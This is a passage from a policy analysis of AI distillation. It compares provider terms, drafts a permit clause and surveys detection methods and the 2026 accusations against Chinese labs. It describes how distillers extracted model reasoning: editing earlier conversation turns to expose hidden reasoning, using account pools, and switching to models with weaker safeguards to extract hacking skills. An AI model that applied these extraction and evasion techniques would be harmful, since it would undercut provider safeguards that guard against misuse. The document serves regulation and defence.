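OpenAI (2023) already told customers in March 2023 not to use outputs to develop models that compete with its own. The table compares newer texts: OpenAI's business agreement of May 2025, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the general terms of Google (2026), Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* and Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025). The last row is the MIT licence, a short open-source licence that the Chinese company DeepSeek chose for its R1 model.

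| Text | What users may not do | Exceptions and conditions | Who owns the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, business customers | Use outputs to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products | Customers may train classifiers that they keep to themselves, and fine-tune OpenAI's own models | The customer |
| Anthropic, business customers | Use the service to train competing AI models, or help others do so | Anthropic can approve exceptions | The customer |
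| Google, general terms | Use AI-generated content to develop machine-learning models or related AI technology | A service's own terms prevail if the two conflict | Google claims no ownership |
| Google, Gemini API | Use the service to develop models that compete with it | None for training | Google claims no ownership |
| Meta, Llama 4 | No ban on training with outputs | If the trained model is public, its name must begin with "Llama" | No clause on outputs |
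| DeepSeek, R1 (MIT licence) | No ban on training with outputs | Copies of R1 must carry the licence text | No clause on outputs |

Small differences in wording change what these clauses cover. Read literally, OpenAI's ban on using outputs to "develop" a rival model could include asking ChatGPT to debug that model's training software. Anthropic's clause restricts the purpose for which a customer accesses Claude. A customer who used Claude to write summaries for its website, and later decided to train on them, could argue that it never broke the rule. OpenAI's wording covers the later decision because it restricts the use of the output.

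Google has used both broad and narrow bans. Its *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023) banned all use of the services to develop machine-learning models. The Gemini API terms ban this only for competing models, while the ban in the general terms of July 2026 is not limited to competing models. A Gemini API customer would probably rely on the narrower ban, since a service's own terms prevail over the general terms if the two conflict. But Google could reply that they don't conflict, because a customer can obey both.

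Anthropic's help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* lets customers train specialised tools that classify, search or summarise text. But it prohibits using outputs as "training targets", the answers that a model learns to reproduce. A summariser trained on Claude's summaries therefore seems to be both allowed and prohibited.

Meta dropped its ban in 2024. The Llama 3 licence, issued that April, forbade using outputs "to improve any other large language model" except Llama 3 and its derivatives. "Improve" is broader still than "develop", and could cover a researcher who used Llama to label what the parts of another model do. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024), a lawyer's comparison of the two licences, notes that the clause was gone by July.

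Under the licenses for Llama 3.1 and later versions, a developer can train on the outputs but has to put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name if they distribute the model or make it available. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* also points out that the company cannot see the outputs of models that others have downloaded, so it would have had trouble policing the old ban.

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, reportedly adopted a rule that binds the developer of the student model instead of the teacher's customers. *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023* (Stan, 2026) cites a report by The Information that the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, forbade its researchers to distil rivals' models. He is said to have accepted slower progress as a result, and several smaller Chinese companies have since overtaken ByteDance. This is weak evidence of how much a ban slows a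 developer, because those companies differ from ByteDance in many other ways.

### Why a permit cannot copy these clauses

Most of the bans apply only to competitors, so they are poorly matched to danger. Anthropic gives safety as one reason for its rule, because a model trained on Claude's outputs will lack Claude's safeguards and Anthropic cannot monitor it. But this is also true of models that do not compete with Claude. A ban on competitors might cover a start-up that sold a harmless homework chatbot, but it would not cover an intelligence agency that trained a hacking model for its own use.

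A contract also binds only the people who accept it. If a customer posts a million answers online and a stranger trains on them, the stranger hasn't broken any agreement with the provider. A rule like ByteDance's avoids this problem because it applies to whoever does the training, but a company's internal rule binds only that company.

The contracts do little to limit the companies that wrote them. Anthropic promises not to train on business customers' content, which includes the outputs those customers receive, and OpenAI makes a similar promise unless the customer agrees to the training. But either company can generate as many outputs of its own as it likes and train a successor on them. For a regulator, this is the largest omission, because the permit holder can transfer more of its model's ability to a new model than outsiders can.

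A company can also waive or withdraw its own rule. Anthropic can approve exceptions and can change its terms on 30 days' notice, and Meta dropped its ban between two releases three months apart. A permit therefore has to set out the rule's wording instead of requiring the holder to enforce its own terms of service.

A permit can regulate training on model outputs without settling who owns them. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, assign ownership of outputs to the customer and still restrict training on them.

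### A full ban, a threshold or registration

The simplest rule would forbid training any model on Model A's outputs, but it would block much more than distillation. The holder could not use reinforcement learning to correct a fault in Model A, because that method trains a model on its own outputs. The holder also could not use Model A's outputs to train the filters that screen dangerous requests.

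A ban with a minimum threshold could exempt this work. The threshold should not be set in training compute, because good student models can be trained with so little. Assuming each chip ran at 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, training the *s1* student took only about 10^19 FLOP. A ban that started at that level would cover much university research.

Capability is a better measure, but a regulator can test a student model only after training, so it has to test the teacher model beforehand. If the teacher is dangerously good at hacking, the permit can restrict training on its outputs about hacking without restricting training on its poems or tax advice. The regulator can still test the student before release, in case it learned to hack from general programming examples.

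Under a registration rule, most training could go ahead, but the developer would have to tell the authority which teacher model it used, how many outputs it trained on and for what purpose. The authority could receive far more notices than it can read, because even hobbyists could easily use 10 million tokens of Model A's output, which cost $10 at $1 per million tokens. Registration therefore needs a simple notice for medium-sized projects, with officials reviewing only the largest or most sensitive ones.

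### Counting the teacher's computation

A counting rule adds some or all of the teacher's computation to the student's official total, so that laws with a training-compute threshold are more likely to cover the student, but it does not itself forbid anything.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, describe the loophole that such a rule would close. A developer can train an expensive teacher, distil it into a cheap student, and report only the cost of the student. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, for which DeepSeek reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure left out the cost of R1, which they say gave V3 much of its ability. But DeepSeek also built R1 on V3's base model, so anyone adding the two totals would have to avoid counting that base model twice.

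Casper and colleagues would count everything a developer spends on a project, including teacher models and abandoned versions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommends leaving abandoned versions out. Casper and colleagues would allow two exemptions, which the developer would have to justify in an itemised report:

- models and data that others have released for free
- work that only reduces risks to society and does not make the model more capable

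To stop a developer from publishing a half-finished model and then using it as a free resource, they suggest counting anything that developer released in the previous six months or so.

The exemption for free resources would favour open teachers. If a developer trained a student model on outputs from GLM-5.2, whose weights are public, none of the teacher's computation would count toward the student's total, even though open models were better teachers than the strongest closed ones in the 2026 studies of agents. When a developer buys outputs from another company, Casper and colleagues seem to count the computation used to generate them, but not the computation used to train the seller's model.

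Suppose a developer trains a student with 32 billion parameters on 3.2 × 10^10 tokens from Model A, as in the earlier example. The table leaves out the compute used to train the student's base model, which would be the same in every row.

| What the rule counts | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Training the student on the outputs | 6 × 10^21 |
| The same, plus generating the outputs | 1.3 × 10^22 |
| The same, plus training Model A | 1.001 × 10^25 |

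The EU's AI Act uses the middle method to decide whether a model presents systemic risk. The recital that Pistillo and Villalobos quote counts "synthetic data generation", which covers the computation used to produce the outputs, but it does not mention the computation used to train the teacher. The Commission's 2025 guidelines do add the original model's computation, but for a different decision, whether a distilled model counts as a general-purpose model at all.

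New York's original RAISE Act did not need to add a teacher model's training to its student's, because a student of a frontier model also counted as a frontier model. Since the amendment of March 2026, only the student's own training counts, so someone who distils another developer's frontier model may have no duties under the Act. Neither version would cover a student of Model A, which is itself too small to be a frontier model.

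Pistillo and Villalobos propose two remedies. The law could cover every student whose teacher exceeds the threshold, or it could lower the threshold tenfold for distilled models, to 10^25 operations in the United States and 10^24 in the EU. Neither would cover the student in the table. Its teacher, Model A, does not exceed the current threshold in either jurisdiction, and training the student and generating its data together take about one-eightieth of even the lowered EU figure. Pistillo and Villalobos say distillation reduces training compute by up to ten times, but the reductions in their own examples range from 60% to 50 times.

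Adding all of Model A's training compute to the student's total would put the student just over the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which Model A only equals. The student would be presumed to pose systemic risk, while its stronger teacher would not. A university project that used only 1,000 answers would also have the same 10^25 FLOP added to its total. The full sum is therefore better suited to reporting than to triggering duties. A permit can require the holder to list each part of the sum separately, so the authority can see how much the student depends on its teacher.

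### Defining the terms

Anthropic's terms define **outputs** as responses that the service generates to a customer's inputs. A permit needs a wider definition, because the holder can also train on token probabilities, grades and reasoning that customers never see. The definition should also cover translations and paraphrases. Otherwise a developer could have another model rewrite every answer and claim that the results were not Model A's outputs.

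**Training** means changing a model's parameters. It does not include putting an output in a prompt, storing it in a search index or using it to test a finished model. The definition should cover both outputs that the model learns to reproduce and outputs used to select its other training examples.

**Derived model.** The permit has to say how much of Model A's output a student can train on before it counts as a derived model. A threshold set as a percentage of the training data would be easy to avoid, since a developer could mix the outputs into trillions of tokens of web text. A fixed number of tokens is harder to avoid. It should apply to the student's whole training set, however many accounts the developer used to collect the outputs. Outputs from a derived model should also count, or the developer could avoid the threshold by training an intermediate student between Model A and the final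 one.

**Knowledge.** A developer that trains on a large collection of web pages, as DeepSeek did for V3, cannot tell who or what wrote each page, so nearly every developer would break a rule that had no knowledge test. But if the rule covered only what a developer actually knew, developers would avoid asking where their data came from. The test should therefore include anything a developer could learn from its own records or its supplier's labels. A company that buys "expert reasoning data" from a seller who refuses to name the source should count as knowing.

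### Five test cases

Suppose the holder wants to train a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of Model A's output and sell it as a smaller, cheaper version of Model A. The company contracts would not restrict this. The permit should allow it with approval and keep Model A's conditions on the new model until the authority has tested it. Generating the tokens would take 2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 23 days of the holder's allowance for internal work.

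A graduate student might collect 1,000 reasoning traces of 10,000 tokens each for a paper, much as *s1* did with Gemini. Google's general terms would forbid this, while OpenAI's would forbid it only if the resulting model competed with its products. The permit should allow it, because the data come to only 10 million tokens and open-weight models could supply similar data.

AI-written web pages should be exempt when a developer collects them along with everything else. The exemption should not apply if the developer picks out Model A's answers, or pays someone to post them online and then downloads them as public text.

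A developer might also have Model A grade a million answers that its own model wrote. The grades total perhaps a million tokens but influence everything the student learns, so the count should include the text that Model A graded. At 2,000 tokens per answer, that is about 2 billion tokens, enough to need approval. Anthropic's ban on "training targets" would not cover this case, because the student never learns to reproduce a grade.

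Finally, an engineer at another AI company uses Model A to write software that trains the company's own model. The software helps produce the model, but Model A's text does not become training data, so the rule should not apply. A rule that covered this use would cover most software companies that build models. If the company later trains a coding model on its own programs, the ones Model A wrote do count. At ten tokens a line, the company would reach 10 million tokens after a million lines of that code. Its records would usually show which code came from Model A.

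### A clause for Model A

The clause combines registration with a stricter rule for dangerous subjects. It sets no limit on the student's training compute.

1. "Output" means anything that Model A computes from an input, including hidden reasoning, tool calls, token probabilities and grades. It includes copies, translations and rewritten versions.
2. "Training with outputs" means changing a model's parameters by using outputs as examples, or by using them to grade or select examples. The amount is the number of tokens in those outputs, plus the tokens in any text that they graded or selected.
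3. A "derived model" is a model that starts from Model A's parameters, or one whose training used more than 10 million tokens of outputs. The outputs of a derived model count as outputs of Model A.
4. The holder shall notify the authority at least 30 days before it trains a derived model. It shall wait for approval if the training will use more than 1 billion tokens of outputs or start from Model A's parameters. The notice shall state the purpose, and list separately the computation for training the new model, generating the outputs and training Model A.
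5. The holder shall not, without approval, train any model with outputs that give practical help in attacking computer systems or making biological or chemical weapons. This applies to any amount.
6. Model A's permit conditions apply to every derived model that needed approval, until the authority has tested the model and released it from them.
7. The holder shall include the duties in paragraphs 4 to 6 in every customer's contract and shall not waive them. It shall send customers' notices to the authority within seven days.
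8. Updates to Model A itself need no notice or approval under paragraph 4 if together they use no more than 10^23 FLOP in any 12 months.
9. Paragraphs 4 to 6 do not apply to:
   - a model that can only sort, score or search text, unless someone uses it to train another model
   - training that only teaches a model to detect or refuse dangerous requests, if the developer records why it adds no other ability
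   - public text, unless the developer knew or should have known that it was selecting Model A's outputs
10. A developer "should know" whatever its own records and its suppliers' labels would show. If a supplier refuses to name the source of AI-written data, the developer shall treat the data as outputs of Model A.

The exemption for classifiers comes from OpenAI's agreement, which allows them only if the customer does not distribute them. The permit drops that restriction because selling a spam filter does not make it more dangerous. It adds a restriction on using a classifier to train another model, because a classifier that scores answers can pass on Model A's judgement just as direct grading would.

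The limit of 10 million tokens is a compromise. The *s1* dataset was about that size, so projects below the limit can still transfer a useful skill, such as competition mathematics. A limit of 1 million tokens would cover projects that use as little as $1 worth of output, including many more student projects, with little benefit if those students could learn the same mathematics from an open model. This reasoning doesn't apply to hacking and weapons, so paragraph 5 has no minimum.

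Paragraph 10 is deliberately harsh on data buyers, and it will sometimes attribute text to the wrong model. A developer that bought text from an unnamed model might have to file a notice about Model A when the text came from GLM-5.2. The developer can avoid this by buying from a supplier that keeps records.

As a permit condition, the clause binds only the holder and, through their contracts with the holder, its customers. It does not bind a developer that gets the outputs from a reseller, because that developer has not agreed to it. To bind that developer, the legislature would have to put paragraphs 1 to 6 into the licensing statute as a duty on anyone who trains a model, or the authority would have to include them in the developer's own permit.

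## Detecting that a model was trained on another's outputs

The clause for Model A requires anyone who trains a model on more than 10 million tokens of its outputs to give notice. A developer that wants to hide such training won't give notice, so the authority needs another way to detect it. It can check the records of the company that runs the teacher model and test the student model.

The teacher model's records can show who collected its outputs, how many and when, but rarely what the collector did with them. Tests of the student model can show that the outputs shaped it, but not who collected them or whether the student's developer knew where they came from.

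### Evidence in the teacher's records

A distiller usually spreads its requests over many accounts, so the provider looks for signs that the accounts are connected. For its February 2026 accusations, Anthropic compared internet addresses, payment methods, timing and request metadata, the technical details that software sends with each request. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic, and Anthropic used the metadata to trace them to specific researchers. Metadata in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's activity matched its public product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

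Prompts are also evidence, though mostly in bulk. A single request for careful data analysis looks ordinary, but Anthropic treats it as a warning sign when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The NSA, CISA and FBI also advise providers to watch for new accounts that go straight to their maximum usage, and for subscriptions used far more than their price would suggest.

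All of these signs have innocent explanations. A company that labels documents sends millions of similar prompts. A reseller's accounts share payment methods even if its customers are unrelated. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so a Chinese company that uses it through a reseller breaks the rules whether or not it trains on the answers.

Resellers also make it hard to count each company's requests. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated traffic. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that some accounts in a pool it attributes to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The total number of requests could therefore be correct even if some are attributed to the wrong company.

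Anthropic expresses "high confidence" in its attributions but gives no error rate for them. It does say that the classifiers that block attempts to extract Claude's reasoning wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026). Suppose the rate is 0.1%, one request in 1,000 comes from a distiller, and the classifier catches 90% of those. Out of a million requests, it would flag 900 correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. A single flag is therefore weak evidence against a customer. Repeated flags are stronger evidence, unless the customer's normal work resembles extraction and triggers the same mistake every time.

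The teacher model's records occasionally contain evidence of the training itself. Anthropic reports that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. Logs of that work would be better evidence than any pattern of requests.

### Evidence in the student

The simplest sign that a model was trained on another's outputs is that it gives the other model's name as its own. Early users of DeepSeek-V3 found that it sometimes called itself ChatGPT. This suggests that V3 was trained on ChatGPT's answers, but these may have come from the web pages DeepSeek collected, which it acknowledges contained many of them. A developer can also delete the other model's name from the training data, so a model that gives its own name may still have been trained on another's outputs.

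In September, Anthropic alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work. If so, a customer who asked Moonshot's Kimi for its name might have received Claude's answer. Investigators should test a copy of the student model's weights, because an online service may be running a different model.

Shared errors are harder to remove. Two good models will both answer most questions correctly, so agreement on wrong answers is more informative. Suppose a student and its suspected teacher both miss 100 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. If their errors were independent, they would pick the same wrong option about 33 times, and 60 matches would be more than five standard deviations above that. But models that learned from the same web pages share misconceptions. If unrelated models match 55 times,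 60 is unremarkable. An investigator therefore has to compare the student with several models that certainly did not train on the teacher's outputs, and such models are becoming hard to find.

A watermark is a hidden statistical preference in a model's choice of words. In a common design, a secret key splits the vocabulary in half before each token, and software makes the model favour one half. The split changes with the preceding text, so readers don't notice the preference. Anyone with the key can count how often a text uses the favoured half. Unmarked text should use it about 50% of the time.

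A student model trained on watermarked text can pick up a faint version of the watermark's preference for half of the possible tokens. If 51% of the tokens in a 62,500-token sample fall in the favoured half, the count is five standard deviations above the 50% expected without a watermark. This would occur by chance about once in 3.5 million tests, provided the investigator counts repeated phrases only once. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues used access to the student's weights to detect such training when only 5% of the training text was watermarked, with a probability of less than 1 in 100,000 that the result would occur by chance.

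That error rate does not cover cases where customers posted watermarked answers online and the developer collected them along with other data, which is the most likely innocent explanation. Rewriting the answers can also weaken the watermark.

A provider can reduce the problem of public text by planting a distinctive mark only in its answers to suspected accounts. The mark might be an unusual variable name in code, or an odd but harmless answer to an obscure question. Suppose the provider plants 20 such answers, and an unrelated model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving each one. An unrelated model would then match five of them by chance less than once in 60 billion tests. Other customers never received the marked answers, so they could not have posted them, but the suspected accounts could still have published or sold them.

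The three US agencies recommend something similar for another purpose. Providers would subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers to make the data less valuable. An honest customer under suspicion would then unknowingly receive worse answers, a harm that marks avoid if they leave the answer correct.

A statistical fingerprint relies on habits that nobody deliberately planted in a model, such as its vocabulary, layout and length of answer. Investigators train a classifier on text from known models and apply it to the student's outputs. Students readily pick up such habits, as the 2023 imitation study found, and the habits may pass through several generations. If Z.ai distilled Claude to build its GLM models, as Anthropic alleges, a start-up that trained only on GLM's outputs could acquire some of Claude's habits. A match would correctly show that the start-up's model descends from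 Claude, but it would wrongly implicate the start-up in distilling Claude directly.

### The accusations of 2025 and 2026

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI accused it of distilling OpenAI's models, a dispute that Interconnects discusses. OpenAI said it had evidence but did not publish it. OpenAI made similar claims against DeepSeek in February 2026, according to the Ukrainian news report *Китайці стверджують, що не крали іноземні ШІ технології* (Сизов, 2026).

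On 23 February Anthropic published its report on 16 million exchanges made through about 24,000 accounts. The report gave outsiders far more to examine than OpenAI had, including a count for each company and the attribution methods. Anthropic did not publish the underlying logs, and all its evidence came from the teacher model's side.

In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million Claude responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). It made the accusation in a letter seen by Reuters (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, and US claims of "IP theft" followed. Outside researchers objected that nobody had shown evidence of distillation (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

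The three US agencies issued their advisory on 8 September. They named six companies and described billions of tokens extracted over millions of exchanges, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Anthropic's report followed two days later and named seven companies.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts | What Anthropic alleges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | More than 3,500 at the peak | Collected Claude's reasoning to train Qwen models |
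| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation | Forwarded customers' requests to Claude and saved some answers |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | Not given | Forwarded customers' requests and collected reasoning |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 273 in one operation | Collected reasoning, then used Claude to clean it |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | More than 1,500 | Replayed its own users' conversations through Claude |
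| SenseTime | Not given | Not given | Not given | Bought transcripts from data vendors |
| MiniMax | Not given | Not given | Not given | Ran a reseller through a shell company |

The periods differ too much for the table to rank the companies. For two weeks in July, Anthropic attributed about 80 times as many exchanges to DeepSeek as it had attributed to the company in February. Either DeepSeek had greatly expanded its use of Claude or Anthropic had become much better at detecting that use.

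An exchange also doesn't necessarily become training data. Moonshot saved at least some of the answers it forwarded, but Anthropic does not say what share. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean text it had already collected. The counts are therefore better evidence of how much these companies used Claude than of how much they learned from it.

The two September documents are hard to reconcile on whether Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The agencies say Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Fable 5 for that purpose. Anthropic reports that only one of its misuse cases involved Fable or a Mythos-class model, and the only attempt on Fable it describes is one that Zhipu abandoned. Some of Moonshot's traffic may still have gone to Fable, since Anthropic says only that the vast majority of traffic in one operation went to Opus. The agencies may also have had other sources.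 But Anthropic, which held the account records, did not publicly confirm the agencies' claim.

On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

### The replies, and what outsiders could check

The replies have come mostly from the Chinese government. Сизов reports that in July an assistant foreign minister, Liu Bin, called the fuss over distillation mistaken and counterproductive. The same month, the government accused American companies of training on Chinese material, according to AFP's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

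After the advisory, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning urged the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", according to Chan's *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). She attributed China's progress to self-reliance but said she had not read the specific reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China, says FM* (2026).

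Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that China's Commerce Ministry called the US claims groundless and said distillation is a common, neutral technique that American companies also use. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate method, but it objects to fake accounts, stolen payment cards and copying without permission. The ministry's reported answer doesn't address those objections.

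DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to Chan's request for comment. Alibaba had not responded to the state-run Global Times in June either. The newspaper quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, who said the accusations were meant to hold back Chinese technology. Anthropic accused SenseTime three months later. DeepSeek has denied deliberately adding OpenAI's outputs in V3's final training phase, but that denial predates the 2026 accusations and does not cover later models.

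Outsiders could test some of this without anyone's cooperation. If a company has published a model's weights, anyone can compare the model's errors and habits with Claude's and check whether the resemblance increased sharply between versions. A customer who saved answers from Kimi or DeepSeek in July could check whether the published weights were likely to have produced them. The token-comparison tests that auditors use to check an operator's logs could be adapted for this, though the result would be less certain without the original settings. A mismatch would support the forwarding claim but would not show which model produced the answers.

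Other checks need one side to open its records. Anthropic could show a neutral auditor its logs and explain how it linked the accounts. The accused companies could let the same auditor search their training data for matching text. Agreement among American providers is weaker corroboration than it looks, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have worked together against distillation since April and may be relying on the same leads.

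### Defences and their measured effect

Distillers particularly want a model's reasoning, and Anthropic has tested how much protection it gains by showing only a summary. According to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report, a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Training on summaries lowered the score by 8.6 points, a real loss, but the student was still capable.

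Anthropic encrypts Claude's full reasoning and sends it to the customer's software, which returns it with the next message so that Claude can continue its work. Distillers found that they could sometimes make Claude reveal the reasoning by editing the earlier conversation. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API now returns an error if the instructions, tools or messages before any piece of reasoning have changed. On four models, including Opus 5.5, this check applies to accounts opened since 31 August. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it applies to everyone. On some models, only the account that produced the reasoning, or a linked one, can reuse it, so a distiller gains less by moving transcripts to a new account after a ban.

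Anthropic also runs a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning. The company has closed tens of thousands of accounts, often within two hours of a campaign's start. It can demand proof of identity if an account shows signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, but it has published no separate figure for distillers stopped by these identity checks.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites "early evidence" that the new methods combined reduce the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. More precisely, Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that distillers extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. Anyone with an account can still get final answers.

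The estimate is Anthropic's own, and Radar Digital notes that nobody has measured it independently. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so if a distiller learned to avoid detection, the measures would appear to have worked. Anthropic says that no skilled and determined distiller has yet tried to defeat all the measures together, and that it cannot predict how long the effect will last.

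Even if the estimate is right, the remaining exchanges may be enough to train on. A cut of 90 to 99% in Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would leave 1.5 to 15 million. Raoof and colleagues nearly doubled a student model's average score with 100,000 records. The defences make large-scale collection slower and more expensive, but a patient distiller who chooses tasks well could still gain a great deal.

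Distillers can also switch to other models. Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Fable, then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards. A permit condition on one provider will mostly push distillers to other providers unless the authority imposes it on all providers with similar models.

### Costs to ordinary users and researchers

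Preserved thinking breaks some legitimate software. Many agents shorten a long conversation by rewriting its earlier parts, and others insert reminders or change the available tools partway through. Their developers have to either adopt Anthropic's replacements for these methods or let the API discard the affected reasoning. Discarding it can make the model write many more tokens, which the customer pays for. A researcher who edits a conversation to see how the model reacts faces the same choice.

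If a provider received a billion legitimate requests a day, a classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would block a million of them. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests, including those suspected of distillation, if the classifier's false-positive rate is below 0.1%. The charge discourages repeated attempts, but customers blocked by mistake pay for an answer they never receive.

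Identity checks are most burdensome for people with unusual accounts. In February Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because distillers often exploited them. Students and independent researchers also use these accounts.

Detection also raises privacy concerns. Anthropic's September report describes what some of Moonshot's and DeepSeek's customers had typed, including police records and company code. Those customers had never chosen to send their data to Anthropic. The details help show that forwarding took place, but they also show how much a provider reads when it investigates. Anthropic has given up payment for trillions of tokens by refusing distillers' traffic, 许 reports, and a provider with weaker finances might prefer not to investigate.

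### A case against one developer

Suppose the holder of Model A finds 2,000 accounts that share payment cards and send similar prompts. Together the accounts have collected 5 million answers of 2,000 tokens each, or 10^10 tokens, and several connected from Developer B's network. Developer B has since released a model and sent no notice.

The table starts from an assumed 20% chance that a developer like B trained on Model A's outputs. Each row shows two invented rates, which are how often the evidence would appear if B had trained on them and how often it would appear if B had not. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the factor by which the evidence multiplies the odds that B did.

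| Evidence | If B trained on the outputs | If it did not | Chance that B did |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's model calls itself Model A | 30% | 15% | 33% |
| Traces of Model A's public watermark | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Linked accounts | 60% | 5% | 75% |
| Linked accounts and watermark traces | – | – | 92% |
| A mark planted only in answers to the 2,000 accounts | 50% | 0.1% | 99% |

From the accounts alone, the regulator could conclude that B probably obtained the outputs. That justifies demanding B's training records but not imposing a penalty, because B might have been comparing products or forwarding its customers' requests. The watermark alone shows that Model A's text reached the student model by some route, possibly the public web.

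The combined figure of 92% assumes that the two pieces of evidence would not have the same innocent cause, but they might. If B forwarded its customers' requests and the customers posted the answers online, B could have both linked accounts and a watermarked model without meaning to distil anything. Even at 92%, about one in 13 accused developers would be innocent.

The planted mark is much stronger evidence because it connects the student to those particular accounts. B could still say that it bought the data from a vendor, but under the clause on outputs that would not be a defence if the vendor had refused to name its source. The regulator learns less if the mark is absent. Half of guilty developers would pass the test in this example, so a negative result lowers the probability of guilt only from 75%, the estimate based on the linked accounts, to 60%.

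### Records that would make proof easier

The regulator could avoid much of this inference by reading B's training records, but only if B's developer had to keep them. The regulator would put paragraphs 3 to 5 below in the permit of every developer it licenses, because Model A's permit holder cannot impose them on other developers.

1. The holder shall keep the account, payment reference, network address, time and token count of each request to Model A for one year. It shall also keep an 8-byte code calculated from each 50-token passage that the model writes.
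2. The holder shall deposit its watermark keys and planted marks with the authority before it uses them. A mark shall not make an answer wrong or unsafe.
3. A developer shall record the source, supplier, date, number of tokens and stage of use for every dataset on which it trains a model.
4. For three years after release, the developer shall keep all data from the later stages of training, a random sample of one in 10,000 documents from the first stage, and saved copies of the model from each stage.
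5. Within seven days of a request, the developer shall let inspectors search these records and test the model on its premises. Inspectors may take away only their results.
6. Before the authority penalises a developer, it shall disclose the evidence and known error rates, and allow 30 days for a reply. It may withhold details that would identify other customers or reveal marks still in use.

The codes in paragraph 1 let inspectors look for Model A's text in B's data without a library of everyone's conversations. If Model A used its whole monthly allowance and a quarter of its tokens were output, the codes for that month would take up about 2 terabytes. Some passages will match by accident or because they are standard text, such as a software licence, so inspectors should look for documents with many matches. Inspectors cannot use the codes to find text that another model has rewritten. The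 codes also reveal a little about customers, because anyone who guesses a passage can check it against the list, so hospitals or law firms with zero retention might need an exemption.

Paragraph 4 treats the stages of training differently because they differ in size. The first stage might use 10^13 tokens of mostly web text. If 10^10 of those tokens came from Model A, the sample would contain about 500 of Model A's 2,000-token answers, which is plenty. If only 10 million did, there is about a 61% chance that the sample would contain none. Small collections have the most influence in the later stages, where the data is small enough for a developer to keep all of it. The 20 billion tokens that Lambert gives for Olmo 3 would take up about 80 gigabytes, less than many laptops hold.

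A dishonest developer could leave a dataset out of its records. Inspectors could test for this by taking one saved copy of the model, repeating a short stretch of training with the recorded data, and comparing the result with the next saved copy. Small numerical differences are normal, but a missing dataset should produce a larger one. The test needs the exact order of the data and access to the developer's chips, so inspectors would use it on only a few short stretches, preferably late in training. The developer should not know in advance which stretches the inspectors will choose.

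## Enforcing a ban on training with outputs

The evidence against Developer B is useful only if someone can act on it. The holder of Model A can close accounts and sue. A government can blacklist or sanction a foreign company, even one that has never dealt with the holder.

### Closing accounts

A provider can close an account on suspicion, without proving anything to a court. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, found that AI developers had suspended some accounts to enforce their terms, but none had sought damages or an injunction. None appears to have done so in the disputes of 2026 either.

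Closing an account does little to stop a distiller who has others, and Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, notes that new accounts tend to replace closed ones. A distiller can also move to another provider. Providers could slow this by sharing what to look for, but Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* cites an April report that uncertainty about antitrust law was limiting what they shared. A permit could reduce the problem by requiring each holder to report signs of fraud to the authority, which would pass them on to other holders.

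### Suing for breach of contract

To win a contract claim, a provider has to show that the customer accepted the terms, that a court can enforce them, and that the customer broke them.

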